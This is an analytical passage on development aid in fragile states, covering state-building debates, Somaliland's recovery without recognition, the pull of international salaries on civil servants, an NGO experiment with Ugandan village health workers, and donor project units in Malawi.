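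The World Bank's *Delivering basic services in low-accountability environments* reports a debate in which Adekeye Adebajo put the critics' objections about state weakness and accountability to Collier. Oxfam complained in *Haiti Reconstruction* that Collier's plan for Haiti largely left out Haitian civil society. Collier's design partly answers Adebajo, because public officials would practise choosing, paying and checking providers, even if they did not run the new clinics. Blum and Rogger also cite a few recent studies in which citizens thought well of governments that could organize the delivery of aid. Collier recommends starting with a pilot, and argued in 2009 that little would be lost by failure because no successful model of large-scale service delivery existed in post-conflict states.

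Politicians may not want a permanent agency of this kind, especially if they cannot control its jobs and contracts. The governments of Timor-Leste, Sierra Leone and Liberia gave health care back to public servants after an emergency phase in which NGOs provided most of it. Blum and Rogger suspect that politicians' desire to control public resources was part of the reason.

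## The case that states build themselves, and Somaliland as its example

Some researchers think a state's future depends mostly on bargains among its own rulers, fighters, merchants and taxpayers, and on how much time those bargains have had to settle. They doubt that outsiders matter as much as critics and defenders of substitution both assume. The Center for Global Development argues that outsiders can rarely change how a fragile state works unless its elite makes a durable commitment to stability and growth, and it names Rwanda as one of the few successes. Even a government that depends on aid keeps some control, because it can choose which help to accept and whom to work with.

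### Form without function

In *Fragile States*, a background paper for the World Bank, Pritchett and de Weijer (2010) try to explain why many governments still cannot do basic tasks after decades of reform. A government can give its police uniforms, ranks and an organization chart within months, but getting them to enforce the law takes far longer. Pritchett and de Weijer call copying form without function "isomorphic mimicry", after flies that evolved to look and buzz like bees but have no sting.

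Mimicry can be a sensible strategy for the people who run an organization. If nobody measures whether the police solve crimes, a police chief can keep the approval of ministers and donors by adopting the recommended procedures and buying equipment. An officer who tries something new has no figures to show that it works, and superiors may see only a departure from the approved model. A pilot project may succeed in one district and never spread. The organization falls into a capability trap, staying weak because nearly everyone in it has a reason not to change it.

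De Weijer (2011), in *Changing the rules of the game*, gives an example from hiring. Foreign advisers persuade a ministry to recruit on merit, but the personnel officer uses the new procedure to keep out unwanted candidates and bypasses it to hire friends. The ministry now has a modern hiring system on paper, so an assessor who checks whether the rules exist will raise its score.

This argument is a problem for anyone who wants donors to put capacity building first, because building can produce mimicry as easily as substitution can produce dependence. It is much less of a problem for Baser's indirect approach, which leaves the clerks in charge. But Pritchett and de Weijer admit they have not proved that copying foreign institutions does harm, and they do not object to copying technical methods, such as a cheap way to desalinate water.

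### How many decades a fragile state would need

To estimate how long reform takes, Pritchett and de Weijer use the bureaucratic-quality rating in the *International Country Risk Guide*, which runs from 0 to 4. The 18 fragile states in their data averaged 1. They set a modest target of 2.5, the rating of Kenya or Malawi at the time, and divide the gap by an assumed pace of progress:

years needed = (2.5 − 1.0) / points gained per year

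| Assumed pace | Points per year | Years to reach 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile states' own record, 1985 to 2009 | Below zero | Never |
| Average of the countries that were not fragile | 0.013 | 116 |
| From 0 at independence to 1 fifty years later | 0.02 | 75 |
| Average of the 20 fastest improvers | 0.075 | 20 |
| Guyana, the fastest country to cross the target | 0.125 | 12 |

De Weijer later repeated the figure of 116 years in a magazine article, but it is one of the weaker numbers in the table because it comes from an average of countries that rose and countries that fell. Suppose ten countries start at 1, and over 24 years three rise to 2.5, three fall to 0 and four stay where they are. The average gain is 0.15 points, or 0.00625 a year, so the formula gives 240 years to reach 2.5, even though three of the ten countries did it in 24.

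The same thing happens in the paper's real data. The average country made no progress on corruption between 1985 and 2009, so the formula gives an infinite wait, but Indonesia went from below the fragile states' average to above the target in those years. The paper's check against the World Bank's governance indicators implies that a fragile state moving at the average pace would need 2,646 years to reach the target for government effectiveness. This check has another flaw, because the World Bank rescaled those indicators so that the world average was zero in every year, so by definition the average country could hardly improve.

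Pritchett and de Weijer acknowledge that progress need not be steady and that their scenarios are not predictions. They also note that countries tend to be called fragile after a recent decline, so their past trend may understate their prospects. The estimates at the bottom of the table survive these objections. Even at Guyana's pace, a fragile state would need 12 years, while many reform plans allow three to five. Progress this fast is also rare, since Indonesia was the only country in the sample to make the crossing on corruption.

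### Too much weight too soon

Pritchett and de Weijer think unrealistic deadlines can do damage by hurrying reform, even though a government that aims high and falls short may still have improved. They call this hurried reform "premature load bearing" and compare it to an athlete running on an injury. An organization is under stress when its employees would gain by acting against its goals. For example, if the duty on a $1,000 shipment is 10 percent, an importer who bribes a customs officer saves at most $100. At 100 percent, the importer saves up to $1,000 and can offer a much larger bribe.

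Customs records from Kenya and Pakistan fit this account. The rate that officials actually collected rose with the official rate until the official rate reached about 60 percent, then levelled off. This is good evidence that rules can require more than an office can enforce, but weaker evidence that overload destroys capacity the office already had, because the collected rate did not fall.

The Afghan land registry is a more complete failure. An American-funded survey that began in 1966 had covered only a fifth of the country's arable land by 1977 and had produced no title deeds. The government's later development strategy nevertheless planned to start registering titles in every part of the country, as one task among many. That government raised about $9 per citizen in 2006. The United States government raised $526 per person in 1902, at 2006 prices, when it had neither an income tax nor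 a central bank.

Some Afghan ministries did improve quickly. According to De Weijer, the rural development ministry became a model of reform after 2002 under a gifted minister and ran a well-known village programme. Its offices in Kabul and the provinces had begun to work together when a new minister with different methods took over. By 2011, after nine years of solid effort, the ministry was crumbling, and De Weijer calls it a "paper tiger". A single ministry can't show what caused the decline, but it suggests that even real skills may depend on political protection.

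### Recovery without intervention

In *Autonomous Recovery and International Intervention in Comparative Perspective*, Weinstein (2005) asks whether some states would recover better if outsiders stayed away. He defines autonomous recovery as achieving lasting peace, less violence, and political and economic development after a war, without international intervention. The idea comes from European history, where rulers who needed money for war built tax offices and gave taxpayers rights in return for revenue. Weinstein expects similar state-building only when a group faces a serious threat to its survival, has to raise money at home, and cannot get foreign help to pay for the fighting.

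Part of the argument is that a clear victory settles who rules. Weinstein cites research in which 85 percent of civil wars that ended in victory did not resume, compared with half of those that ended in negotiation. In his own count of African wars after 1975, 46 percent of those without a UN intervention did not resume for at least ten years, compared with only a quarter of those with one. But Weinstein notes that the UN may have gone to the hardest wars. Matanock tried to address this problem with a matched comparison of missions that governments had invited, and the results favoured intervention.

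Weinstein's main examples of victors who built institutions are Uganda and Eritrea. Yoweri Museveni's rebels set up elected councils in Ugandan villages to supply food, recruits and intelligence, and turned them into local government after taking power in 1986. Eritrea's rebels had also run elected assemblies during the war, and the economy grew by 7 percent a year from 1994 to 1997, before a ruinous war with Ethiopia from 1998 to 2000. Both countries are now poor examples of representative government. Eritrea has held no national election since independence, while Uganda abolished presidential term limits in 2005 and Museveni stayed in power. Uganda also received a great deal of aid after the war, so only the origins of its institutions were autonomous.

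Weinstein chose successful cases and says that they illustrate the argument without testing it. A test would need to include countries that outsiders ignored and that did not recover. He doesn't recommend staying out of every war, and cites the 800,000 deaths in Rwanda as a result of staying out. Somaliland is his most useful example because its rulers built a state largely through negotiation, after failing to impose one by force.

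### How Somaliland got a government

Somaliland is the north-western part of what used to be Somalia, with between 2 and 3.5 million people in the 2000s. It declared independence in May 1991 after the fall of the dictator Siad Barre, whose forces had left barely a tenth of the buildings in its capital, Hargeisa, standing. No state recognized it for the next 34 years, so its government could not receive ordinary aid. *Peace-Building without External Assistance* (Eubank 2010) argues that this exclusion helped Somaliland.

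The rebels who had beaten Barre in the north formed the first government, but they had very little money and soon split along clan lines. In 1992 they tried to take over the port of Berbera, partly to pay for a national army. The clan that held the port resisted, and the fighting lasted five months and killed more than 600 people. In an open letter, the clan said it was ready to take part in a national economy and a national force, but would not accept special military rule for Berbera alone. The government lost, and the president agreed to negotiate as its opponents were advancing on Hargeisa.

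Three national conferences followed over eight months, ending in the town of Borama in 1993. Somalilanders paid for nearly all of this themselves and so controlled the agenda. By contrast, Phillips (2016), in *When less was more*, counts at least 17 internationally sponsored rounds of talks for Somalia as a whole, including a conference in Nairobi that ran for over two years and ended only when the Kenyan authorities held a farewell party for the delegates.

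The Borama settlement gave clan elders their own house of parliament, with the power to choose the president. The new president, Mohamed Ibrahim Egal, came from the port of Berbera's clan on his father's side and from his predecessor's clan on his mother's. The government then gained control of Berbera by agreement, and by September 1995 the port was bringing in an estimated $10 million to $15 million a year.

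Merchants needed the port open because they exported livestock through it. According to Eubank, they lent the new government $6 million to $7 million and provided food for demobilized militiamen and for the new army and police. Many former fighters joined these forces, so demobilization also put armed men on the public payroll. The biggest lenders received a monopoly over the regional livestock market, which angered smaller traders.

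The settlement soon broke down. The former president's clan objected to its share of seats, and the government spent about $4.5 million re-equipping its army for more fighting. A larger conference in Hargeisa, with 315 elders, gave the clan better representation and ended the conflict by 1997. Voters approved a constitution in 2001. Two years later the incumbent, who belonged to a minority clan, won a presidential election by 80 votes out of nearly half a million, and no violence followed.

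### Whether aid would have prevented the bargain

Eubank estimates how much aid Somaliland would have received as a recognized state. The median country in sub-Saharan Africa got about $47 of aid per person each year between 1991 and 2004. For 2 million people, that comes to $94 million a year, more than six times the highest estimate of what the port was worth. A president with that money could have kept fighting the port's clan and would not have needed the merchants' loans. Eubank also thinks ordinary people accepted a new state more readily because it had no income of its own. Barre had received large amounts of aid, and many Somalilanders associated foreign money with oppression.

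This is the critics' claim about taxation, one of their four mechanisms, in a country where outsiders did stay away from the treasury. It depends on what would have happened if donors had sent aid, which Eubank acknowledges nobody can know. They might have sent much less than the median to a government that was fighting over its own port. Eubank also worked from published accounts and did no interviews. The second round of fighting is a further difficulty, because it came after the government had secured the port's revenue, and local revenue can also pay for a war.

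Tests of the idea across Africa have not settled it. *Taxation, foreign aid and political governance* (Asongu 2014) used data from 53 countries for 1996 to 2010 and found the hypothesis invalid for the continent as a whole. *On Taxation, Political Accountability and Foreign Aid* (Asongu 2015) reported that data from the same number of countries over the same years "broadly" confirmed it. Because the result changed this much between versions, it should not count for much either way. A need for revenue does not guarantee accountability, since the Taliban have taxed Afghans effectively without giving them a vote.

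In Phillips's somewhat different account, isolation mattered because politicians and merchants could not survive without each other and neither could turn to a foreign patron. Nobody had imposed a deadline or a model constitution, so they could build a chamber around clan elders, which a donor might have considered backward. The process also left people out. Phillips thinks this may have helped the agreement hold, though donors usually assume that a more inclusive settlement will last longer.

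Phillips (2020) goes further in a later book, *When there was no aid*, arguing that weak institutions can themselves help to keep the peace. Somalilanders know that the police and army could not contain a new war, and they remember the last one, so they avoid actions that might start it. They also see peace as what separates them from Somalia. *Doing better without aid* (2021), a Devpolicy review of the book, sums up its message to aid workers as "your role is less significant than you think". If Phillips is right, Somaliland is better evidence about peace than about state capacity, because a country can be calm while its ministries can do little.

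### What the state does, and who does the rest

Somaliland's government had a budget of $20 million to $40 million a year from 1999 to 2007, or at most $20 per person. About 80 percent went to administration and security and only 10 percent to social services. In nominal dollars, the budget reached about $180 million in 2013 and $250 million in 2015, and passed $300 million by 2020. Inflation explains only a small part of the increase. The government still had trouble taxing large telephone companies, but it got better at some things, such as running elections. Many people voted more than once in the local elections of 2012, and a biometric register largely stopped this in the presidential election of 2017.

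The government's low spending on services matters because outsiders were providing some of them. Eubank reports that aid agencies and NGOs received between $30 million and $43 million for work in Somaliland in 2002, although probably less than half was spent there. By 2009 the government put the figure at $79 million a year, about twice its own budget. Nearly all of this aid bypassed the government. Local businesses, fees and Somalis abroad also paid for universities, water systems and a maternity hospital.

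Somaliland therefore cannot show that a state does better when its own staff do all the work, because it had bypass aid in health and education, though almost no foreign money in its treasury. Its history supports the claim that rulers who need taxes have to bargain, but it is weak evidence on whether clinic staff lose skills when NGOs take over. Infant mortality in 2000 was 113 deaths per 1,000 births, about half the average of 224 for Somalia and Somaliland together. Peace, trade and NGOs may all have contributed to that difference, and the rate was still terribly high. Eubank is also wary of NGO aid. About 500 local NGOs had registered by 1999, many of them to win foreign contracts, and only a small minority were functioning.

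### Other explanations for Somaliland's success

Somaliland and southern Somalia differed long before 1991. Britain governed the north lightly, mainly to secure meat for its garrison at Aden, and left clan elders with more authority than Italy did in the south. If elders made the conferences work, this history deserves some of the credit. But colonial rule can't be the whole explanation. The elders could not stop the fighting in 1992 until the government was losing, and in Puntland, to the east of Somaliland, three regions agreed on a common government after three months of talks in 1998 even though Italy had ruled there. Puntland did have advantages of its own. Weinstein points out that most of its people belonged to a single sub-clan and that its traders wanted one set of tax checkpoints instead of many.

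The northern economy also gave armed groups less to seize. Herders can move their animals away from a militia. In the south, factions fought over farmland, irrigation pumps, food stores and urban property. Aid was therefore far from the only difference between north and south, which makes Somaliland a poor natural experiment, although Phillips calls it a powerful one.

Remittances from relatives abroad, sometimes said to have replaced aid, came to roughly $200 million a year in the late 2000s, at least five times the government's budget. They surely helped families to rebuild houses and pay school fees without the state. But the money went to households and businesses, so a president who wanted a share still had to persuade people to pay taxes. During the war against Barre, financiers near the Ethiopian border had held and passed on donations from abroad, which prevented commanders from controlling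 the money. Remittances weaken the claim that Somaliland managed without outside resources, but not the claim that its government had to bargain for revenue.

The most serious objection is that the bargain left some people out. Eubank notes that smaller clans had no representation at Borama, and many people in the eastern regions never accepted independence. In February 2023 fighting broke out in the eastern town of Las Anod between Somaliland's army and local clan forces who wanted to belong to Somalia. The army shelled the town for months and lost its main base there in August. Its need for the port at Berbera had forced Somaliland's government to compromise with the clan that held it. The government seems to have needed much less from Las Anod, so a system that gives influence to those who supply revenue may have offered the town very little.

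### Recognition and outside money

Somaliland's isolation was ending well before any country recognized it. Britain and Denmark helped set up the Somaliland Development Fund, which began work in 2014. The government could apply for project funding, but an outside manager held the money. In 2016 DP World, a Dubai port company, won a thirty-year concession to run the port of Berbera. Officials still collect revenue from the port, but a foreign investor now has a say in an asset that clans once fought and bargained over.

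Israel and Somaliland recognized each other on 26 December 2025, according to Somaliland Sun's *Israel Presents Credentials to Somaliland and Begins Building Its New Embassy* (2026). Israel Herald's *Breakaway region opens first embassy in Israel* reported that Somaliland opened an embassy in Jerusalem in June 2026, when Israel was still the only state to recognize it. Israel's ambassador presented his credentials in Hargeisa in late October, and work began on an embassy there. Israel's recognition has not given Somaliland access to the main sources of official lending, because other governments would have to approve its membership of the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank.

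Eubank warned in 2010 that large sums of aid could undo the relationships that had kept Somaliland's rulers accountable. The danger is probably smaller now. In the early 2000s, $94 million a year in aid would have been at least twice the government's budget. By 2020 it would have been less than a third of the budget, and the tax office already had two decades of experience.

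## Do international salaries drain the civil service?

Critics often say that outside administration takes a government's best people, and the pay gap behind this claim is easy to find. *Economic Impact of Peacekeeping* (Carnahan, Durch and Gilmore, 2006) compares what UN missions paid local staff with what governments paid for similar work. It uses the UN's salary figure for a mid-level administrative officer in each place, and government salaries collected from interviews and from World Bank staff.

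| Place | UN mission, per month | Government, similar job | Government, senior official | UN pay as a multiple of government pay for a similar job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timor-Leste | $210 | $123 | $360 | 1.7 |
| Haiti | $626 | $238 | $952 | 2.6 |
| Kosovo | €790 | €145 | €667 | 5.4 |
| Sierra Leone | $363 | $30–50 | $600 | 7–12 |
| Burundi | $558 | $40 | not given | 14 |
| Liberia | $578 | $25 | $1,400 | 23 |
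| Democratic Republic of Congo | $763 | $25 | $75 | 31 |

These multiples are rough. Elsewhere in the study, Carnahan and colleagues put the gap in Kosovo at only three or four times, and later writers attribute to them multiples of 25 for Liberia and 40 for Congo. UN staff also got regular pay and often health care, which makes the true gap larger. On the other hand, an official on $25 a month presumably had some other income. Still, no plausible correction would close the gap in Congo, where a UN administrative officer earned ten times as much as the most senior official in the agriculture department. Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda*, cite later research that found a similar pattern in Congo, where a financial assistant earned $87 a month from the government and $583 from an American NGO.

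UN pay is high partly because the Flemming principle, a rule from the 1940s, requires UN agencies to match the pay of the best employer in the country. The rule made sense in cities with plenty of skilled workers and other good employers, but after a war the best employer may be another aid agency. Other outside organizations then base their pay on the UN's, with donors usually paying a little more and NGOs a little less. A mission has little reason to economize, since raising local wages by half would add less than 1 percent to most missions' budgets, while the same rise would add about 20 percent to many governments' budgets.

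A government that tries to compete may therefore damage its finances. In Timor-Leste, the UN's pay scale pushed up civil-service salaries, and the lowest government wage, $85 a month, became the minimum wage in practice, compared with about $40 in a neighbouring Indonesian province. In Kosovo, foreign officials at the finance authority based government salaries on those of nearby countries instead. This was cheaper, but Kosovars in government offices worked beside UN staff who earned several times as much for similar jobs.

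Pay gaps gave officials a reason to leave, but Carnahan and colleagues found no study that had counted how many did. They heard many anecdotes, including a report that everyone at the UN's radio station in Sierra Leone had come from the government's station. Missions employ few people relative to a country's population (1,355 local staff in Congo in 2004–05), but the researchers argue that fewer than a hundred capable officials may be enough to drive reform in a weak bureaucracy. Ministries can also lose potential recruits, since even the researchers' own drivers were often university graduates.

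International NGOs may get more of the blame for high pay than they deserve. DeMattee and Rutherford (2021), in *Biases in low-information environments*, collected 843 salaries for Haitian staff at 77 private employers in 2011. International NGOs appeared to pay more than other employers for comparable jobs, but the difference faded once the analysis accounted for what the same job paid in the employer's home country and whether the employer had joined a commercial pay survey. Employers in the survey paid about $13,500 a year more than those outside it, in a sample where the median salary was $7,500.

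DeMattee and Rutherford think managers who know little about local wages rely on whatever figures they have. But only six of the employers had joined the survey, and five of those were international NGOs, so the result may just pick out the richest organizations. The sample also has no government or UN jobs. Still, it suggests that a ministry in Haiti was competing with foreign employers in general, and that pay restraint by charities alone would not have protected it.

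### Why a donor would hire people its own projects need

Donors keep hiring officials away from ministries that they also depend on. Knack and Rahman (2004), in *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients*, explain why with a model of a donor deciding how many government administrators to hire. Hiring an able official improves the donor's project but leaves the government with fewer people for everything else, including projects that other donors fund. The donor takes that loss into account only if it funds some of the other projects or cares whether they succeed.

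A simplified version shows how this works. Let G be the donor's gain from hiring one official, after paying the salary, and let C be the loss to all other projects in the country. The donor funds a share s of those other projects. Its concern for the rest is a, which runs from 0 for no concern to 1 for as much concern as it has for its own. The donor hires the official if

G > C·[s + a·(1 − s)]

Suppose that G is $30,000 and C is $100,000. A donor that funds a tenth of the other projects and gives no weight to the rest counts only $10,000 of the loss, so it hires the official. A donor that funds half of them counts $50,000 and leaves the official in the ministry. The small donor would also leave the official there if a were 0.3, because it would then count $37,000. If ten small, indifferent donors each hire one official, which is a sensible choice for each donor's own project, they gain $300,000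 in total and do $1 million of damage.

Knack and Rahman tested the model's predictions against ratings of bureaucratic quality in aid-receiving countries from 1982 to 2001. Ratings tended to fall where aid came from many donors, each with a small share, and where multilateral agencies such as the World Bank provided a smaller share of the aid. Knack and Rahman treat the multilateral share as a sign of how much donors care about one another's projects.

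Both results fit the model, but the test uses no data on hiring. Many small donors could also weaken a ministry by making its officials write many separate reports, which is one of Ghani and colleagues' complaints. A crisis could also both attract new donors and damage the bureaucracy.

Later work, including a 2017 re-examination in *World Development*, found less cause for alarm. *Aid fragmentation and aid effectiveness*, by Dreher, Gehring and Michaelowa, reports that splitting aid among many donors has few harmful effects on growth, school enrolment or bureaucratic quality, except in countries that lack administrative capacity. That exception covers nearly every fragile state. It also fits the model, because a country with thousands of trained accountants loses little when a donor hires one of them.

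### Village health workers in Uganda

The Ugandan study by Deserranno and colleagues is much better evidence, because it observed hiring directly and the outsiders went to villages chosen at random. In about 2009, Uganda's government tried to place two volunteer health workers in every village in the study area. The workers visited homes with pregnant women or young children, and the government gave them five days of training, a uniform and free medicines. Few people were both able and willing to do this work unpaid. By May 2010, 73 of the study's 127 villages had one worker and the other 54 had none.

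In June 2010 a large international NGO entered 66 of the villages, selected at random, and recruited about one part-time health worker in each. The NGO's workers made similar visits and gave similar free care, but they also sold soap, condoms and other household goods on commission. They earned an average of $19 a month for about thirteen hours of work a week, which was very low for an international salary but more than the government paid, which was nothing.

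In villages that had no government health worker, the NGO raised the share of households that had received care from any health worker in the past year by 31 percentage points. But in villages that already had one, the NGO hired that worker about half the time. Two and a half years later, there was about one fewer government worker for every two of these villages that the NGO had entered. The total number of health workers had still risen, but the share of households receiving care from any of them was 14 percentage points lower, a fall of nearly a quarter.

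To find out why, Deserranno and colleagues grouped the villages based on whom the NGO had hired. The changes below are for villages the NGO entered, relative to similar villages it did not.

| Situation in the village | Households receiving care from any health worker | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| No government worker before | Up 33 points | 84 fewer |
| The NGO hired the government worker | Down 24 points | 64 more |
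| The government worker stayed and the NGO hired someone else | Up 7 points, possibly by chance | 39 fewer |

In the villages that lost their government worker, infants died about as often as in villages that had never had any health worker. This comparison is only descriptive because the NGO's villages were chosen at random but its hires were not. For example, the villages where it hired the government worker were smaller. The researchers adjusted for size, distance to clinics, wealth and earlier infant deaths, but the villages may also have differed in unmeasured ways. This problem does not affect the finding that care fell overall where a government worker had been present.

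Care got worse even though the same person was still in the village and was now paid, probably because the NGO paid for sales rather than health visits. Other surveys suggest that a government volunteer spent about ten hours a week on health work, while the NGO's workers spent three to five of their thirteen weekly hours on it. Government workers who applied to the same NGO in another part of Uganda were also more likely than non-applicants to say that earning money mattered most in a job. An NGO that paid the same people for home visits might have done much less harm, so the deaths are not good evidence against paying health workers well.

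The NGO also seems to have drawn workers from another public service, the schools. In villages without a government health worker, households were 5 percentage points less likely to report that the local school had opened at least once in the past week, from a starting level of 89 percent. School attendance also fell, though the evidence for this is weaker. Deserranno and colleagues suspect that the NGO had hired teachers for part-time work, but had no data on the teachers.

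*The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2025), the published version of the study, calls the effects on government capacity "nuanced" and puts more weight on the local supply of skilled people. The NGO often hired away the government's worker where such people were scarce, but where they were relatively plentiful, it hired a second person and added to what the government was doing.

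The experiment supports the critics' claim that NGOs poach government workers, but it doesn't support keeping NGOs out. Villages the NGO entered had roughly thirty fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births on average, weighting the change in each kind of village by the number of such villages. The NGO could in principle have avoided the losses by asking in each village whether a government worker was already there. No higher office had this information. Local health facilities were supposed to replace workers who left, but most were too short of staff. The experiment can't show whether the supply of workers would eventually have recovered, because the NGO entered the remaining villages after the final survey.

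Aid can draw officials in Kampala's ministries away from their regular duties even if they don't leave their jobs. *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats* describes experiments in 2023 in which 559 mid-level Ugandan officials read descriptions of hypothetical projects and said how they would divide their working hours. When an aid project paid more, they gave it more time and their regular duties less, even though they preferred government money to foreign money, other things being equal. Because the projects were hypothetical, the true shift in hours could be larger or smaller, but a count of resignations would not capture any of it.

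### Haiti and the choice to emigrate

A skilled official who dislikes government pay can also leave the country. *The internal brain drain* (Lemay-Hébert, Marcelin and colleagues, 2020) argues from research in Haiti that the drain into aid agencies and the drain abroad are part of one equilibrium. International organizations pay local staff more than civil servants earn, which draws people out of government. But they pay local staff much less than foreign staff, which gives local staff a reason to emigrate. Any policy that narrows one pay gap is likely to widen the other.

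The UN salaries from Haiti show the difficulty. The mission paid its local administrative officer $626 a month, while the government paid $238. Suppose a foreign colleague earned $6,000 a month. If the mission cut local pay to $300, its officer would earn only a quarter more than the civil servant, but the foreigner would earn twenty times as much as the officer, up from less than ten. Doubling local pay would ease resentment inside the mission but make government jobs even less attractive.

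Resentment of this kind is well documented. DeMattee and Rutherford cite research across developing countries in which staff found the gap between foreign and local salaries unjust and demotivating. In Angola, an inexperienced European could earn roughly three times as much as a better-qualified Angolan professional in the same position. It is much less clear how often this resentment leads people to emigrate. Lemay-Hébert and colleagues complain about the poor data on Haitian salaries, so their equilibrium is more useful as a warning about side effects than for predicting how many nurses would emigrate after a pay cut.

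### Whether good jobs keep people at home

Defenders of international salaries can argue that if a Haitian ministry can't pay an accountant enough to stay in the country, a job with an aid agency in Port-au-Prince may at least keep the accountant in Haiti, where the ministry could one day rehire them.

*The Charity Trap*, a forum post by DavidNash (2025), mentions this defence while arguing that NGOs pull talent away from businesses and public service, which he calls "brain misallocation". Nick Laing, who works for a health organization in Uganda, replied that the alternative to a very high salary is a lower salary, not unemployment, and that an NGO could hire two people at slightly above the market rate instead of one at double. Laing is probably right about junior jobs, which attract many capable applicants. He makes an exception for top managers, and they are the people who could most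 easily find work abroad.

The defence is stronger in an emergency. Another reply, from a former headquarters employee of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, pointed out that a nurse it hires in a war might otherwise have been a refugee, or have worked without medicine. War also drives out skilled people before any mission arrives. Carnahan and colleagues found that missions received many applications but could rarely fill their posts with people who had the required skills. A mission in such a place takes less from a functioning civil service, but each person it does take is harder to replace.

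Higher pay might also lead more people to train. When the United States gave more visas to foreign nurses between 2000 and 2006, so many Filipinos qualified as nurses that the Philippines ended up with more nurses, even after some emigrated. Aid agencies could have a similar effect if they hired people whose skills a government also needs. In Cambodia, though, universities responded to the demand by opening programmes in development studies, which prepared graduates to work for aid agencies.

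People may also learn useful things from outsiders and bring them back to government. Missions train local staff in English, computing and office work, and a few years in a well-run finance office could be more useful to a ministry than any course. Yet Carnahan and colleagues found little if any sign that mission staff moved into the public sector. The finance office of the UN mission in Kosovo followed up its former staff, and the overwhelming majority of those with new jobs had gone to another international agency. That was a small study of one mission, at a time when many other agencies were still hiring. If all the agencies leave at once, more people might return to government, provided it can afford them.

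Many mission jobs teach little that a ministry could use. Beber, Gilligan and colleagues (2019), in *The Promise and Peril of Peacekeeping Economies*, surveyed people in Liberia's capital and found that the UN mission's spending had mostly created low-skilled service jobs and transferred few skills. The finding covers jobs in businesses that served the mission's staff as well as jobs at the mission itself, so it is weaker evidence about the accountants the mission hired directly. But it casts doubt on the general claim that mission money trains a future workforce.

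In some places the government pays better than other employers. Laing reports that a nurse with a basic certificate in Uganda earned about $350 a month from the government, $300 from an NGO and $100 from most private clinics. One person's figures can't represent the whole country, but they give some reason to doubt that officials everywhere are looking for better-paid work elsewhere. A government that pays more may itself draw staff away from other employers.

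### Pay caps and common scales

The obvious remedy is for donors to agree on salaries. Knack and Rahman's model helps explain why they need to agree, since a small donor that cuts its salaries alone loses good applicants and does little for the ministry. DeMattee and Rutherford describe research on five African countries where health programmes had drawn workers out of public service. Angola and Mozambique aligned salaries across sectors, and South Africa made agreements with foreign-funded programmes not to poach staff. Lesotho, Mozambique and Burundi raised the rewards for staying in public service, in some cases through top-ups to government employees' ordinary pay. Good evidence on how many workers these measures kept is hard to find.

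Capping aid agencies' local salaries at the government's rate would be a mistake in the poorest countries. Few competent accountants would work for an aid agency in Congo at $25 a month, and those who did would need other income. A low cap could leave a project without qualified staff and do nothing to improve the ministry. Devex's *Should donors pay locally hired staff less to avoid government 'brain drain'?* reports that organizations running aid projects in Afghanistan raised this objection when donors there discussed a common pay scale. Those organizations wanted to stay free to set their own pay, but the problem is real. A common scale in Afghanistan would also have had to cover the many Afghans whom donors were paying to work inside ministries.

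Laing's proposal seems more workable: NGOs would survey what private employers pay for similar work and add 20 to 30 percent. They could then recruit good people without offering several times what the nearest clinic can pay. His own organization comes close to this, although he admits that it pays its managers somewhat more. NGO salaries would still be far above government salaries wherever the government pays much less than private employers, and just after a war there may be hardly any private employers to survey.

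Any ceiling on salaries is hard to enforce. Even within the UN, which has a common local scale, Carnahan and colleagues heard many reports of agencies giving jobs a higher grade so they could pay more for the same work. Dozens of separate donors would find it even easier to get around a ceiling by adding a housing allowance or inventing a senior title. They also suggest hiring more cleaners and guards through local contractors, who pay close to market wages. This would help with the general level of pay, but it wouldn't address the loss of the staff a finance ministry most needs.

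For those people, it may be better to limit hiring than to limit pay. A donor could agree not to recruit a district's only accountant, or to wait until the ministry has trained a replacement and then pay for the training. The donor would then bear more of the loss that it ignores in Knack and Rahman's model, and every agency in the country would not have to adopt the same salary scale. But the government would need to know who works for it and where, and Uganda's health ministry did not have that information.

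## Project units and aid that goes around government

When a donor hires a ministry's accountant, the accountant often works in a project implementation unit. Suppose a development bank lends a government $20 million to build schools. The loan agreement may require a unit with a director, an accountant, a procurement officer and a few engineers. The education ministry formally appoints them, though the bank may insist on approving the senior appointments. The unit keeps the money in its own account, invites bids under the bank's rules, pays the builders and reports to the bank. The ministry's accounts and procurement offices may play no part.

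Unit staff typically earn more than civil servants and have contracts that last as long as the project. When the contracts end, the most experienced people look for another project. The ministry may inherit the files, but the unit has arranged them to suit the bank. Five years later, an official could have trouble finding out which firm guaranteed a leaking roof.

Some units outlive their projects. In *Bypassing Government*, Chasukwa and Banik (2019) studied Malawi's Local Development Fund, which grew out of a social fund that the World Bank helped start in 1995. They visited projects in four districts and interviewed 45 people, including civil servants, politicians and donor staff. The fund's management unit had begun awarding grants to local councils as well as managing projects, and Chasukwa and Banik think it did so partly to survive a government restructuring. A unit that survives keeps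 its staff and files, but it can become a lasting rival to the office legally responsible for the work. In Malawi that office was the National Local Government Finance Committee, which has a constitutional mandate to manage development money for councils.

### Inside the ministry or beside it

An embedded (or integrated) unit works within a ministry's chain of command, while a parallel unit answers mainly to the donor. A unit's location doesn't reliably show which kind it is, because a parallel unit can have its offices inside a ministry. Malawi's finance ministry counts a unit as embedded if it passes three of the ministry's four tests. Chasukwa and Banik applied these tests to the Local Development Fund.

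| Test for an embedded unit | Result for the fund's unit |
|---|---|
| The government agency sets the terms of reference for externally appointed staff | Fail |
| The government agency appoints the most senior person | Pass, though donors vet all applications |
| National staff earn no more than civil servants | Fail |
| The unit answers to the government agency and not to the donor | Fail |

An official of the African Development Bank disagreed with this verdict, pointing out that the unit's employees had contracts with the government. But the World Bank covered the unit's operating costs, and some people in Malawi called it a "super-NGO".

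None of the four tests covers whose procurement and accounting rules the unit follows. A unit could pass all four while buying everything under a donor's rules. The ministry's staff would then gain experience, but the ministry's own procedures would go unused. Malawi's procurement law did not apply when the fund spent donors' money. Each donor required its own procedures, and the unit's staff complained that this was confusing and that they had to write a separate report for each donor.

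### What donors get from a unit

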